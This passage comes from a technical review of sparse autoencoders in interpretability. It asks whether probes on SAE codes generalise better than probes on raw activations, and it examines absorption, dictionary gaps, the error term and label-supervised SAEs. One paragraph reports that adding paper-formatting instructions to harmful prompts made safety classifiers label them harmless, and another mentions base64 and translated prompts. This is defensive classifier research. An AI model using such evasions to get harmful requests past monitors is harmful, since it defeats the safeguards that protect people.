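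### Cases where sparse codes transferred better

The best result for sparse codes in a language model comes from Bricken and colleagues' study of prompts about biological weapons. They translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. On this set, the classifier using sparse codes had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations, a larger difference than on the untranslated prompts. Gallifant and colleagues also report that their classifiers using pooled, binarised codes transferred across languages.

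These results need not conflict with those for the living-room latent. That task's label is a particular phrase, and its best latent responded to the phrase in English. A broad topic such as dangerous pathogens may have latents that respond in many languages, and a probe on all the latents can combine them.

Bricken and colleagues added instructions for formatting academic papers to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each. The classifier trained on sparse codes and the one trained on raw activations both labelled almost all of the resulting prompts harmless. The interpretable latents had helped the researchers discover that such instructions could mislead a classifier, but training on the sparse codes did not prevent the error.

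In vision, Olson and colleagues reported that SAEs improve out-of-distribution generalisation. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either an image encoder's final embedding or the sparse code of that embedding. They tested the classifiers on four collections of images from ImageNet's categories: new photographs (V2), sketches, natural photographs chosen to fool classifiers (A), and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons (R). The table gives accuracies in percent.

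| Encoder and input | ImageNet | V2 | Sketches | A | R | Mean of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, raw | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| DINOv2, code | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CLIP, raw | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| CLIP, code | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet, raw | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| ResNet, code | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 |

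The codes beat the raw embeddings in five of the twelve OOD comparisons, including three of the four for DINOv2. But they score nearly nine points lower on artistic renditions with DINOv2, and their mean OOD accuracy is lower for all three encoders. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the codes do better than the raw embeddings on ordinary ImageNet photographs but slightly worse on the OOD average. These figures support a narrower claim than Olson and colleagues make. Sparse codes can help with some shifts in images, but not in general.

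The studies also differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Smith and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 9B IT | Gemma-2-9B | Anthropic language models | DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet |
| What the probe reads | Maximum over tokens, or one fixed token | Last token | Maximum over tokens, or last token | One embedding per image |
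| Classifier on the SAE | 1 to 50 latents, or x̂ | Selected latents | Whole code | Whole code |
| SAE training data | General text, then chat | General text | Text with extra biology | The classifier's own training images |
| Raw baseline | Near-perfect | Tuned logistic regression | Tuned logistic regression | Linear classifier, little tuning |

The two studies that found gains from sparse codes let the classifier use every latent. That cannot fully explain the gains, because Smith and colleagues' probes on x̂ also had no limit on latents and still performed worse.

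In both these studies, the SAE had also trained on data close to the task. Olson and colleagues suspect that training the SAE on ImageNet first made the categories easier for a linear classifier to fit. Smith and colleagues, however, found that adding the probes' own prompts to the SAE's training data did not help significantly.

The strength of the baseline may matter more. Olson and colleagues used the same training settings for both kinds of classifier and acknowledge that more tuning might raise the raw-embedding scores. The DINOv2 and CLIP codes also outperformed the raw embeddings on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so part of their OOD advantage may come from an undertrained baseline rather than better transfer. Width alone does not seem to explain the advantage, because SAEs trained with no sparsity penalty gave about the same results as the raw embeddings.

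### Why the hypothesis may have failed

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent could be expressed with a few simple concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would give each of these its own latent or small group of latents. They list four ways in which this could be wrong:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not let a small probe detect it well.
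- The concepts may be simple, but the SAE's latents may represent them badly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- Accidental patterns may have latents that are just as good as those for the real evidence, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the latter.

They guess that several of these are true at once. Better SAEs could fix the second and third. The first would be a more basic problem if people need concepts that SAEs do not isolate. But it might only mean that "harmful" is a vague label that depends on who applies it. They note that, in that case, it is odd that a linear probe on x transfers so well.

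The other experiments help narrow the list. The first explanation cannot account for the drop on x̂, because a perfect SAE would reconstruct x exactly. The drop suggests that the reconstruction is missing directions or has some other fault. The living-room latent represents its concept badly, or at least more narrowly than its description suggests. Fomin's shortcuts fit the fourth explanation.

Commenting on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing does not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, probes on a few of those latents might transfer no better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. He thought it would be fairer to let people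 use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues' pruning experiment is close to the test Marks preferred, although a language model chose what to prune. Pruning brought a gain of at most 0.052 on the tasks where it worked. Marks's objection is strongest against probes limited to a few latents. It is much weaker against the probes on x̂, which had no such limit and still lost 0.048.

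## Where in the autoencoder is the information lost?

Smith and colleagues' probes scored up to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts when given the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, but that comparison does not show which part of the SAE caused the drop. The dictionary may have no direction for a feature, or one that points the wrong way. Even with a good dictionary, the encoder may activate the wrong latents or set weak ones to zero. A feature can also be fully preserved but spread across so many latents that a small probe misses it.

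In simulations with known features, most of the information loss comes from the dictionary. In real language models, the best-documented problem is that information about a label is scattered across latents, which makes the label harder to read from a few of them but does not remove it from the code.

### A direction the dictionary lacks

The two-latent SAE in the (10a, b) example loses b because neither of its directions has any component along b. Real dictionaries also have gaps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough even though an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. A missing latent doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a probe might still recognise some of the other boroughs from a combination of broader latents.

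Training gives latents to whatever reduces the error most over the training text, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. To test whether training on narrower text would help, O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs on medical text. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every L0. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, whereas the Gemma Scope latents they list include one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

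This suggests that a general dictionary lacks many medical directions, but the comparison favours the specialised SAEs because all the questions had the same layout, and some of the gain may come from learning it. The evaluation covers only reconstruction and interpretability, so it doesn't show whether a probe would predict medical labels any better. For harmful intent, more suitable training text recovered only about a fifth of the performance that Smith and colleagues' probes lost on x̂.

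### Solving for the code

When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, even a perfect dictionary does not settle what the code should be. Take three features that share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. The codes (0.9, 0, 0.6), (1.0, 0.1, 0.7) and (1.9, 1.0, 1.6) all produce the same activation. But if no feature is negative and at most two are active, only the first code is possible. Compressed sensing is the theory of when sparsity leaves only one possible code.

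It also gives the number of dimensions this takes. If s of m possible features are active at once, then with suitably random directions a nonlinear method needs on the order of s ln(m/s) dimensions, while a linear readout needs on the order of (s²/ln s) ln(m/s). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active. The nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000, while a typical activation has about 4,000. These figures leave out constant factors. The paper's simulations suggest roughly doubling the nonlinear figure, which would still be within the 4,000 available.

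The three-feature example shows how a linear probe can fail on new data. Let the label be "the first feature is above 0.5". In the training data, the first and third features each appear only with the second. A probe with weights (1, 0.58) classifies all of this data correctly, because it returns the value of the first feature when that feature is present and never exceeds zero otherwise. In the new data, the first feature appears with the third, and the same probe returns the first feature minus the third. For the code (0.9, 0, 0.6) it returns 0.3, which is below 0.5, so it misclassifies the input. If both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe is right on only 62.5% of the new inputs.

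An SAE with one latent per feature cannot recover the first feature exactly either. The correct weights are (1, 0.58) when the second feature is present and (1, −0.58) when the third is, but a latent has one fixed set of weights.

FISTA, short for "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm", avoids this by solving for the code separately for each input. With the dictionary fixed, it searches for the code that minimises the sum of squared error and an L1 penalty. It repeats the update that Denil ran only once, typically for 100 to 300 rounds, and adds a momentum term to speed it up. An SAE's encoder has to approximate the code in a single pass, and researchers call the resulting shortfall the amortisation gap.

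### Wrong directions or wrong latents?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues used FISTA in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* to find out which half of an SAE fails. They made artificial activations by randomly mixing between 50 and 10,000 features, with ten active at a time, into a smaller number of dimensions. The label was again whether the first feature exceeded 0.5. The first feature appeared only alongside features from the first half of the list during training, and only alongside features from the second half in the test. They applied the same kind of logistic probe to the codes from each method.

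With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 0.97 accuracy on the new combinations at every size. The activations therefore contained the label, and superposition did not prevent its recovery. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the activations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues next kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, this should have repaired the code, but accuracy on new combinations did not consistently improve. The codes' average correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. When FISTA instead used a dictionary learned by alternating between solving for codes and adjusting the directions, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.95. With up to 500 features, this method reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the activations. The researchers therefore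 attribute the loss to the dictionary.

Comparing the learned directions with the true ones supports this. With 100 features, the dictionary learned with FISTA had an average cosine similarity to the true directions above 0.9, while most SAEs levelled off at lower values. The directions' lengths were right, and correcting them further made no difference. With more training data, the FISTA method's correlation rose from about 0.5 at 100 examples to 0.98 at 1,000. The SAEs barely improved, or got worse, with up to 100,000 examples.

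But with 5,000 features, neither approach found the right directions. With 10,000, the FISTA method's correlation fell to about 0.3 and its accuracy dropped below the linear probe's. Learning a large dictionary is hard with either method, and a real language model probably has far more than 10,000 features.

The encoder also seems to lose information. The TopK SAE was an exception with 100 features because its dictionary directions were nearly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. FISTA on that dictionary gave a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. In another experiment with 100 features, the TopK SAE's own codes reached only about 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations, and about half of the latents it activated were wrong. The encoder therefore seems to have been the weak part when the dictionary was good. In a smaller simulation with three features, a larger encoder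 recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but treated every input with a new combination as a familiar one.

With 5,000 features, the encoders score much worse, but these scores are poor evidence against them. The paper matches latents to features by their directions, and the directions here are so far off that no choice of latents could score well. A ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents when ten features were present, and only about one was correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but almost all of them were wrong.

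Nobody knows a real model's true dictionary, but the encoder can still be replaced. Engels, Smith and Tegmark did this for Gemma Scope SAEs in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept each dictionary and its L0 fixed and used gradient pursuit, a greedy method, to search for a better code for each input. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. That fits the simulations, although a small gain in reconstruction could still matter for a label that is only faintly represented.

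### The test on Gemma and Pythia

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained probes on real activations for eight classification tasks, such as identifying the profession in a biography, the rating in a product review and the topic of a news story. The table gives the average test accuracy.

| Input to the probe | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 95.62% | 92.21% |
| SAE code | 94.63% | 92.21% |
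| FISTA code, learned dictionary | 95.79% | 92.38% |

The FISTA codes lead raw activations by 0.17 percentage points on both models. On Pythia, with 1,000 test texts per task, that is about 14 texts out of 8,000. On Gemma, the FISTA codes were ahead on six of the eight tasks. These results do not show that sparse coding is better than using raw activations.

The gap of 1.16 points between the FISTA codes and the TopK codes on Gemma is more convincing, since it has the same sign on all eight tasks and ranges from 0.3 to 2.2 points. It suggests that a sparse code can match raw activations on tasks like these, and that the TopK SAE's loss of about one point was avoidable. But this comparison changes both the dictionary and the encoder, so it doesn't show which change produced the gap. The test texts also came from the same sources as the training texts, because no public benchmark holds out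 particular combinations of concepts in natural language. On Pythia, the training set for the codes had only 50,000 tokens, whereas Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 500 million.

### Signals below the threshold

An encoder can pick the strongest latents correctly and still discard evidence, because many weak signals may add up to a strong one. Suppose a label raises the input to each of 100 latents by 0.2, and each input also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. No single latent separates the classes well, but a probe that adds all 100 values has an AUC of 0.92. If each latent fires only above a threshold of 2, only 2% to 4% of them fire on a given input, and the AUC of the sum drops to about 0.71.

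A better dictionary could avoid this by giving the label one latent with a strong signal, so it is hard to blame the threshold alone. On real models, Tillman and Mossing's last-token probes and Olson and colleagues' probes on their sparsest image codes both improved when they skipped the zeroing step, so in these settings the encoder's directions must have captured evidence that the threshold then removed.

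### Splitting and absorption

The remaining fault leaves the information in the code but spreads it across latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using a task with unambiguous answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and saved the activation at the word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on x and found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The average F1 of these latents varied widely among the Gemma Scope SAEs, but in no SAE did it match that of the probes.

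One of the SAEs, at layer 3, has a latent that fires on most words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe on x classifies that word correctly. A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

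Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is called absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

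The sparsity penalty rewards it. Let p be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and let c be the perpendicular direction of a specific one, such as "short", which never appears without the general one. Both have length 1. An input with both features is p + c. There are two ways to reconstruct it perfectly:

- With latents for p and c, both fire with a value of 1. The number of active latents is 2 and the L1 norm is 2.
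- With latents for p and (p + c)/√2, only the second fires, with a value of 1.41. The number of active latents is 1 and the L1 norm is 1.41.

Every other input has the same training loss with either dictionary, so training favours the second. In a simulation with four features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but learned the second arrangement when one feature could appear only together with another.

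In that simulation, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so the general latent missed a fifth of its positives. Without false alarms, that gives it an AUC of 0.9, while a probe that also uses the specific latent scores 1. On real text, each absorbed word has its own specific latent. A full-dictionary probe can combine these latents only if its training set includes those words, because it can't learn to give weight to a latent that never fired. A probe on x̂ should need fewer examples, even though z and x̂ contain the same information here, because the decoder adds the "starts with S" direction back for every word.

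Splitting is a milder form of scattering. In one SAE at layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Neither has unexplained gaps, and a probe that reads both detects the letter well. Chanin and colleagues counted such cases by adding latents to a probe one at a time and recording a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

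To measure absorption, they looked at words that the probe on x classified correctly but on which none of the split latents activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if a different latent affected the spelling much more than any other did and had a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe on x classifies correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, consistent with the rise Ghosh and colleagues measured as L0 fell. Absorption also occurred in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

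The rate is probably an underestimate, since it misses words whose first letter is absorbed by several latents together. But spelling may be an extreme case, because every common word has its own token, which gives the SAE thousands of specific features that can absorb a letter. It is unclear whether a label like sarcasm has anything comparable. O'Neill and colleagues argue that first-letter tests are not useful for judging absorption in a specialised domain.

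In sparser SAEs, which have a lower L0, the first-letter latents tended to be right when they fired but to miss many words. As L0 increased, they caught more words but also raised more false alarms. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the pattern differed between letters.

### What the error term contains

The error term, e, contains whatever the reconstruction leaves out, so it seems a natural place to look for lost label information. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark used linear regression to predict e from the input activation, x, and explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage alone cannot explain this result. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if the regression had only corrected their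 length, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as x, and its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

They then split e into the part that the regression predicts and the remainder. In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 shrank the predictable part but left the remainder about the same size. They attribute this to the predictable part containing directions that a wider dictionary would learn, which the remainder mostly lacks. They tested this by training new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the remainder, and its latents were somewhat easier to interpret. Consistent with this, the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues left a smaller error than Gemma Scope did, and a linear function of x predicted less of it.

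None of this shows that the error contains information about the labels that the code lacks. In the (10a, b) example, a linear function of x perfectly predicts the error of the two-latent SAE, which has lost b. A linear function of x also perfectly predicts the error of the code that is always 10% too small, even though that code has lost no information.

A regression could also include or miss the faint direction that a label depends on, whether it predicts 72% of the error or 15%. Engels and colleagues measured reconstruction, interpretability and next-token loss, but did not test class labels. Both parts of the error contributed to next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size. Bricken and colleagues provide better evidence that the error can matter for a classifier. They closed the gap between codes and raw activations by adding the predictions of a probe on e.

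### One very large direction

Massive activations can produce a good reconstruction score despite a large error, and Delisle and Tan found that they also affect what the SAE learns. A TopK SAE tends to reconstruct the dominant direction with dozens of latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out, even though one latent pointing along it would be enough. TopK training doesn't penalize the size of the latents, so it doesn't favor the simpler solution. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs used about 63 of the 64 active latents this way on tokens with massive activations, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation.

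To fix this, they subtract the dominant direction from x, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by between 0.8% and 4.9% in the other models.

The remedy had little effect on classifier accuracy. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, and results on single tasks ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better. Even in Qwen, removing a third of the hidden error made little difference. Either the code already contained the evidence for these labels, or a probe with 20 latents could not use what the new SAE added. Probes on the full dictionary would help to decide between these explanations.

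Massive activations are also unlikely to explain the losses that Kantamneni and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope codes. For the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 SAEs, the typical share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction is only 2% to 5% higher than the reported share. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the reported share. For Qwen Scope, it is about 99 times the reported share, but the two are nearly equal when tokens with extreme activations are left out.

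### Concepts on a curve

So far, a feature has meant a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that some concepts in Llama-3.1-8B instead lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. Examples include the days of the week, which form a loop, and years, ages, temperatures and colours. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

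They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent such a curve. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the space the curve lies in and describes every point on it. In "shattering", each latent covers its own stretch of the curve and few fire together. In "dilution", many latents with overlapping stretches fire at once, and no small group describes the whole curve.

Which of these is best depends on the label. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a flat circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest, so a linear probe can read "weekend" from the circle's two coordinates. No straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. If the SAE shatters the circle into one latent per day, a linear probe can read either label, but it needs two latents for "weekend" and three for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". The four-point example had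 the same trade-off, since one latent per point made ab readable but spread out b.

In simulations with 48 known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer, it shattered the shapes, and with many more it diluted them. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B with far more active latents per input (an L0 of 64, 128 or 256), then reconstructed each curve from a growing number of latents. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which they take as a sign of dilution. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so fired once a decade, while others responded to the decade. A probe for "before 1950" would have to combine many of them.

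Here again, the information a classifier needs is mostly spread across features rather than lost. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a good reconstruction must preserve the geometry, and the partial reconstructions they show trace the curves. But their SAEs only had to explain 85% of the variance, so they could still lose a fine distinction, such as the one between neighbouring years.

Checking which latents tend to fire together or separately recovered the groups that share a curve for days, colours and temperature. Comparing dictionary directions did not, because latents that share a curve need not point in similar directions. A k-sparse probe that selected whole groups instead of single latents could show how much of the probe's deficit comes from the SAE splitting curves across several latents.

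## Can an autoencoder be trained to keep the information?

Researchers can train an SAE to keep the evidence for a label if they have examples of that label during training. Training without labels has so far produced little or no gain on real classification tasks.

An ordinary SAE can lose a label because its loss doesn't depend on the label. In the (10a, b) example, the two-latent SAE with the lowest squared error loses b, but one with a slightly tilted dictionary keeps it. If the dictionary directions are (10, 1) and (−10, 1), scaled to length 1, the active latent is 10.05 when b is 1 and 9.85 when b is −1, so a probe that adds the two latents predicts b perfectly. The variance explained falls only from 99% to 98%.

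Ordinary training would not produce the tilted dictionary, because its squared error is higher. Adding a loss term that depends on b could change that, even if the term is small. Several methods add such a term. Some use a label for every training example, while others use only a family of possible targets or the network's own output.

### Dictionaries trained with labels

The idea is older than SAEs for language models. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, trained a dictionary and a classifier together. For a given dictionary D, they compute the code z*(x, D) by sparse coding, and a classifier with weights W predicts the label y from that code. They then choose D and W to minimise

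E[ℓ(y, W, z*(x, D))] + (ν/2)‖W‖²

Here ℓ is a classification loss, such as the log loss of logistic regression, and ν sets the penalty on large weights. In the ordinary approach, researchers learn D from unlabelled data first and fit only W to the labels. The joint objective contains no reconstruction error. Reconstruction matters only in computing z*, which is still a sparse code chosen to rebuild x.

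It is hard to work out how a change in D affects the code, because latents switch on and off as D changes and the code has a kink at each switch. Mairal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the expected loss still has a gradient despite these kinks. Their algorithm computes each example's code, then updates D with a formula that involves only the active latents. A bad starting dictionary can lead to a poor solution, so they start from a dictionary learned without labels.

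They used a separate dictionary for each digit and tested the method on MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The table shows the error rates.

| Dictionary elements | MNIST, learned without labels | MNIST, learned with labels | USPS, learned without labels | USPS, learned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.27% | 0.96% | 8.02% | 3.64% |
| 100 | 3.92% | 0.73% | 6.03% | 3.09% |
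| 200 | 2.95% | 0.57% | 5.13% | 2.88% |
| 300 | 2.36% | 0.54% | 4.58% | 2.84% |

On both sets, 50 elements learned with labels outperformed 300 learned without them. Mairal and colleagues point out that a dictionary for classification doesn't need more elements than the input has dimensions, because it only has to capture what separates the classes.

A dictionary fitted to labels works like a layer of a neural network, so the fair baseline on MNIST is a neural network trained on the same raw pixels, rather than logistic regression. Mairal and colleagues cite an error of 0.60% for one such network, about the same as their best result, while logistic regression had an error of 7.2% in Makhzani and Frey's experiments. Likewise, if the encoder of a language model's SAE has trained on the labels, the baseline should be a nonlinear probe on x. Even then, no classifier on the SAE's features can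 do better than the best possible classifier on x.

Labels also help little when the input contains little evidence. In another experiment, the task was to tell whether a small patch came from a painting by Pieter Bruegel the Elder or from an imitation. Training the dictionary with labels raised accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%, each with an uncertainty of about two percentage points.

Mairal and colleagues also describe a compromise for cases where most of the data has no labels:

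(1 − μ) × classification loss + μ × sparse coding loss

The dictionary learns only to reconstruct when μ is 1 and only to classify when μ is 0. Training with this loss gave an error of 5.81% on MNIST with 300 labelled digits and 1.81% with 5,000.

This kind of training addresses two of the reasons a classifier can fail on a code. It favors dictionaries that keep the evidence for the chosen label and encode it in a form the classifier can read. It does not favor concentrating the evidence in a few latents, because the classifier can use all of them.

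### Giving a label its own latents

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, used a joint classifier to concentrate the evidence as well. Their method, ClassifSAE, is meant to explain the decisions of a language model that already works as a text classifier. The labels it trains on are therefore the model's own predictions, whether right or wrong. The loss has three parts:

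λ₁ L_SAE + λ₂ L_class + λ₃ L_sparse

L_SAE is the usual loss of a TopK SAE. L_class is the log loss of a linear classifier whose only input is one group of latents, so training moves the evidence into that group and leaves the other latents free for reconstruction. L_sparse penalises latents that fire too often. With a batch of 500 texts and a target rate of 10%, each latent can fire on 50 texts without penalty, and L_sparse sums the latent's values on any other texts. In the experiments, L_class had 100 times the weight of each of the other two terms.

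Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE on seven models and four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and judging the sentiment of tweets. Each SAE had 10 active latents, and the group for the classifier had 20 latents. They set all latents outside the group to zero, replaced x with the reconstruction x̂, and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same. For comparison, they ran the same test with 20 latents selected from an ordinary TopK SAE and with independent component analysis (ICA), which describes x with 20 statistically independent components and uses no labels. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

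| Model | TopK SAE | ClassifSAE | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 95.5% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 98.1% | 95.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-J | 94.5% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 96.4% | 93.6% |

Using the raw activation changes no predictions, so the raw baseline is 100%. ClassifSAE changes between 1.6% and 4.1% of predictions. Accuracy can fall by at most that much, and may fall by less, since some of the changed predictions were already wrong. But this test uses the model's own later layers, so we can't tell from it whether a probe on the 20 latents would match a probe on x.

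ClassifSAE beats the ordinary SAE on five of the seven models. The largest difference is on tweet sentiment with Llama, where the ordinary SAE preserves 70.5% of predictions and ClassifSAE about 93%. Yet ICA, which uses no labels, does better than ClassifSAE on six models. In a model tuned for one task, 20 dense components evidently hold most of the information needed for the decision. The labels may therefore mainly compensate for information lost to sparsity. But ClassifSAE's latents are more selective, each firing on only about a tenth of the texts, while every ICA component is active on every text.

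ClassifSAE also seems to concentrate the evidence. Le Bail and colleagues deleted one latent at a time and measured how often the prediction changed on texts where that latent had been active. On average, it changed on 10% to 18% of those texts for ClassifSAE and 2% to 16% for the ordinary SAE, and the effect was larger for ClassifSAE in six of the seven models. The method works less well at earlier layers, where the model has not yet combined the evidence from the whole sentence, and including labels in the loss cannot make up for that.

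*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes Guided SAEs, which go further by tying each labelled concept to designated latents during training. The tests covered toxicity, writing style and private attributes. The paper reports that isolating these concepts in this way improves both detection and control of them.

Härle and colleagues also define a score for how well a single latent represents a concept. The score is the accuracy of the best latent times the average of two terms, one of which is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding further latents. This term is higher when the concept is concentrated in one latent, but it can also be higher when the encoder loses information. Suppose the best latent has an accuracy of 0.75 in each of two codes. In one, adding latents raises accuracy by 0.20 on average, so the term is 0.80. In the other,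 the encoder has discarded the remaining evidence, so adding latents brings no gain and the term is 1. Comparing each code with a probe on x would reveal the difference.

### What the labels cost

A code trained with labels is no longer an unsupervised description of the network. If an ordinary SAE has a latent for toxicity, that is some evidence that toxicity is a natural unit in the network's activations, because the SAE was trained without toxicity labels. When researchers use labels to train a designated latent for toxicity, its success shows that the activations contain evidence of toxicity, which a probe on x would show just as well. Good classification also no longer tests whether the SAE has found the network's concepts.

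The training protects only the information needed for the labels the researchers chose. A latent for toxicity doesn't help a user who later wants to detect sarcasm, and it may hurt if the SAE dropped other directions to make room for it. In the (10a, b) example, training an SAE only to classify b doesn't reward it for keeping a.

Labelled data can also contain shortcuts. In the dataset where ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop, a latent trained to detect ChatGPT could learn to detect the full stop instead. Someone inspecting the code could not tell whether the network used that pattern or the latent had learned it only because of how the dataset was assembled.

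ClassifSAE partly avoids this problem because it trains on the network's own decisions. In one example from Le Bail and colleagues, Pythia-1B classified a news report about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news instead of sport. Two latents for sport were active, but a latent for world news responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency. The model itself used this shortcut, and the code helped to expose it. However, a ClassifSAE code describes how the model makes one particular decision, so studying other properties of the text would require a different SAE.

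### Protecting many readouts at once

Deshpande adds a term that needs no labels. It penalises readout distortion, the change in a ridge regression's predictions after one refits it to the reconstructions. With the activations as the rows of X and the corresponding reconstructions as the rows of X̂, the loss is

α ‖X − X̂‖² / ‖X‖² + γ ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖² / ‖K_X Y‖² + sparsity term

Each column of Y is a list of random target values, one for each activation. At every training step, the method draws new targets, uses ridge regression to predict them from X and from X̂, and penalises the difference between the two sets of predictions.

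The main experiment used BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 32 on GPT-2 small. In short trial runs, Deshpande tried seven values of γ and picked the smallest that cut distortion by at least 10% while keeping the squared error within 1% of the ordinary SAE's. Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. The two SAEs in each pair started from the same weights and trained on the same tokens in the same order, but only one had the extra term.

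On new activations, the extra term reduced readout distortion by 10.6%, 10.8% and 11.4% in the three pairs. Squared error did not rise, and fell by up to 0.3%. Making γ eight times as large reduced distortion by about 24% but raised squared error by about 7%. The extra term makes each training step 21% slower, not counting the time the language model takes to produce the activations.

Deshpande compared the new and ordinary SAEs in each of the three pairs on thousands of random targets. The new SAE did clearly better on 67% to 69% of the targets, the ordinary one did clearly better on 9% to 10%, and the rest showed little difference. Knowing that a target benefited in one run barely helps predict whether it will benefit in another. About 32.7% of the targets clearly benefited in all three pairs, compared with the 31.8% expected if the pairs were independent.

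Real labels are a harder test than random numbers. On Deshpande's 113 labelling tasks for Pythia-160M, probes on five latents had an average AUC about 0.004 lower with the new SAE. That result alone would only suggest that the method does not concentrate information in a few latents, and nothing in its loss encourages it to. But probes on the full code and the full reconstruction also showed almost no change, and a benefit should have appeared in the reconstruction probes.

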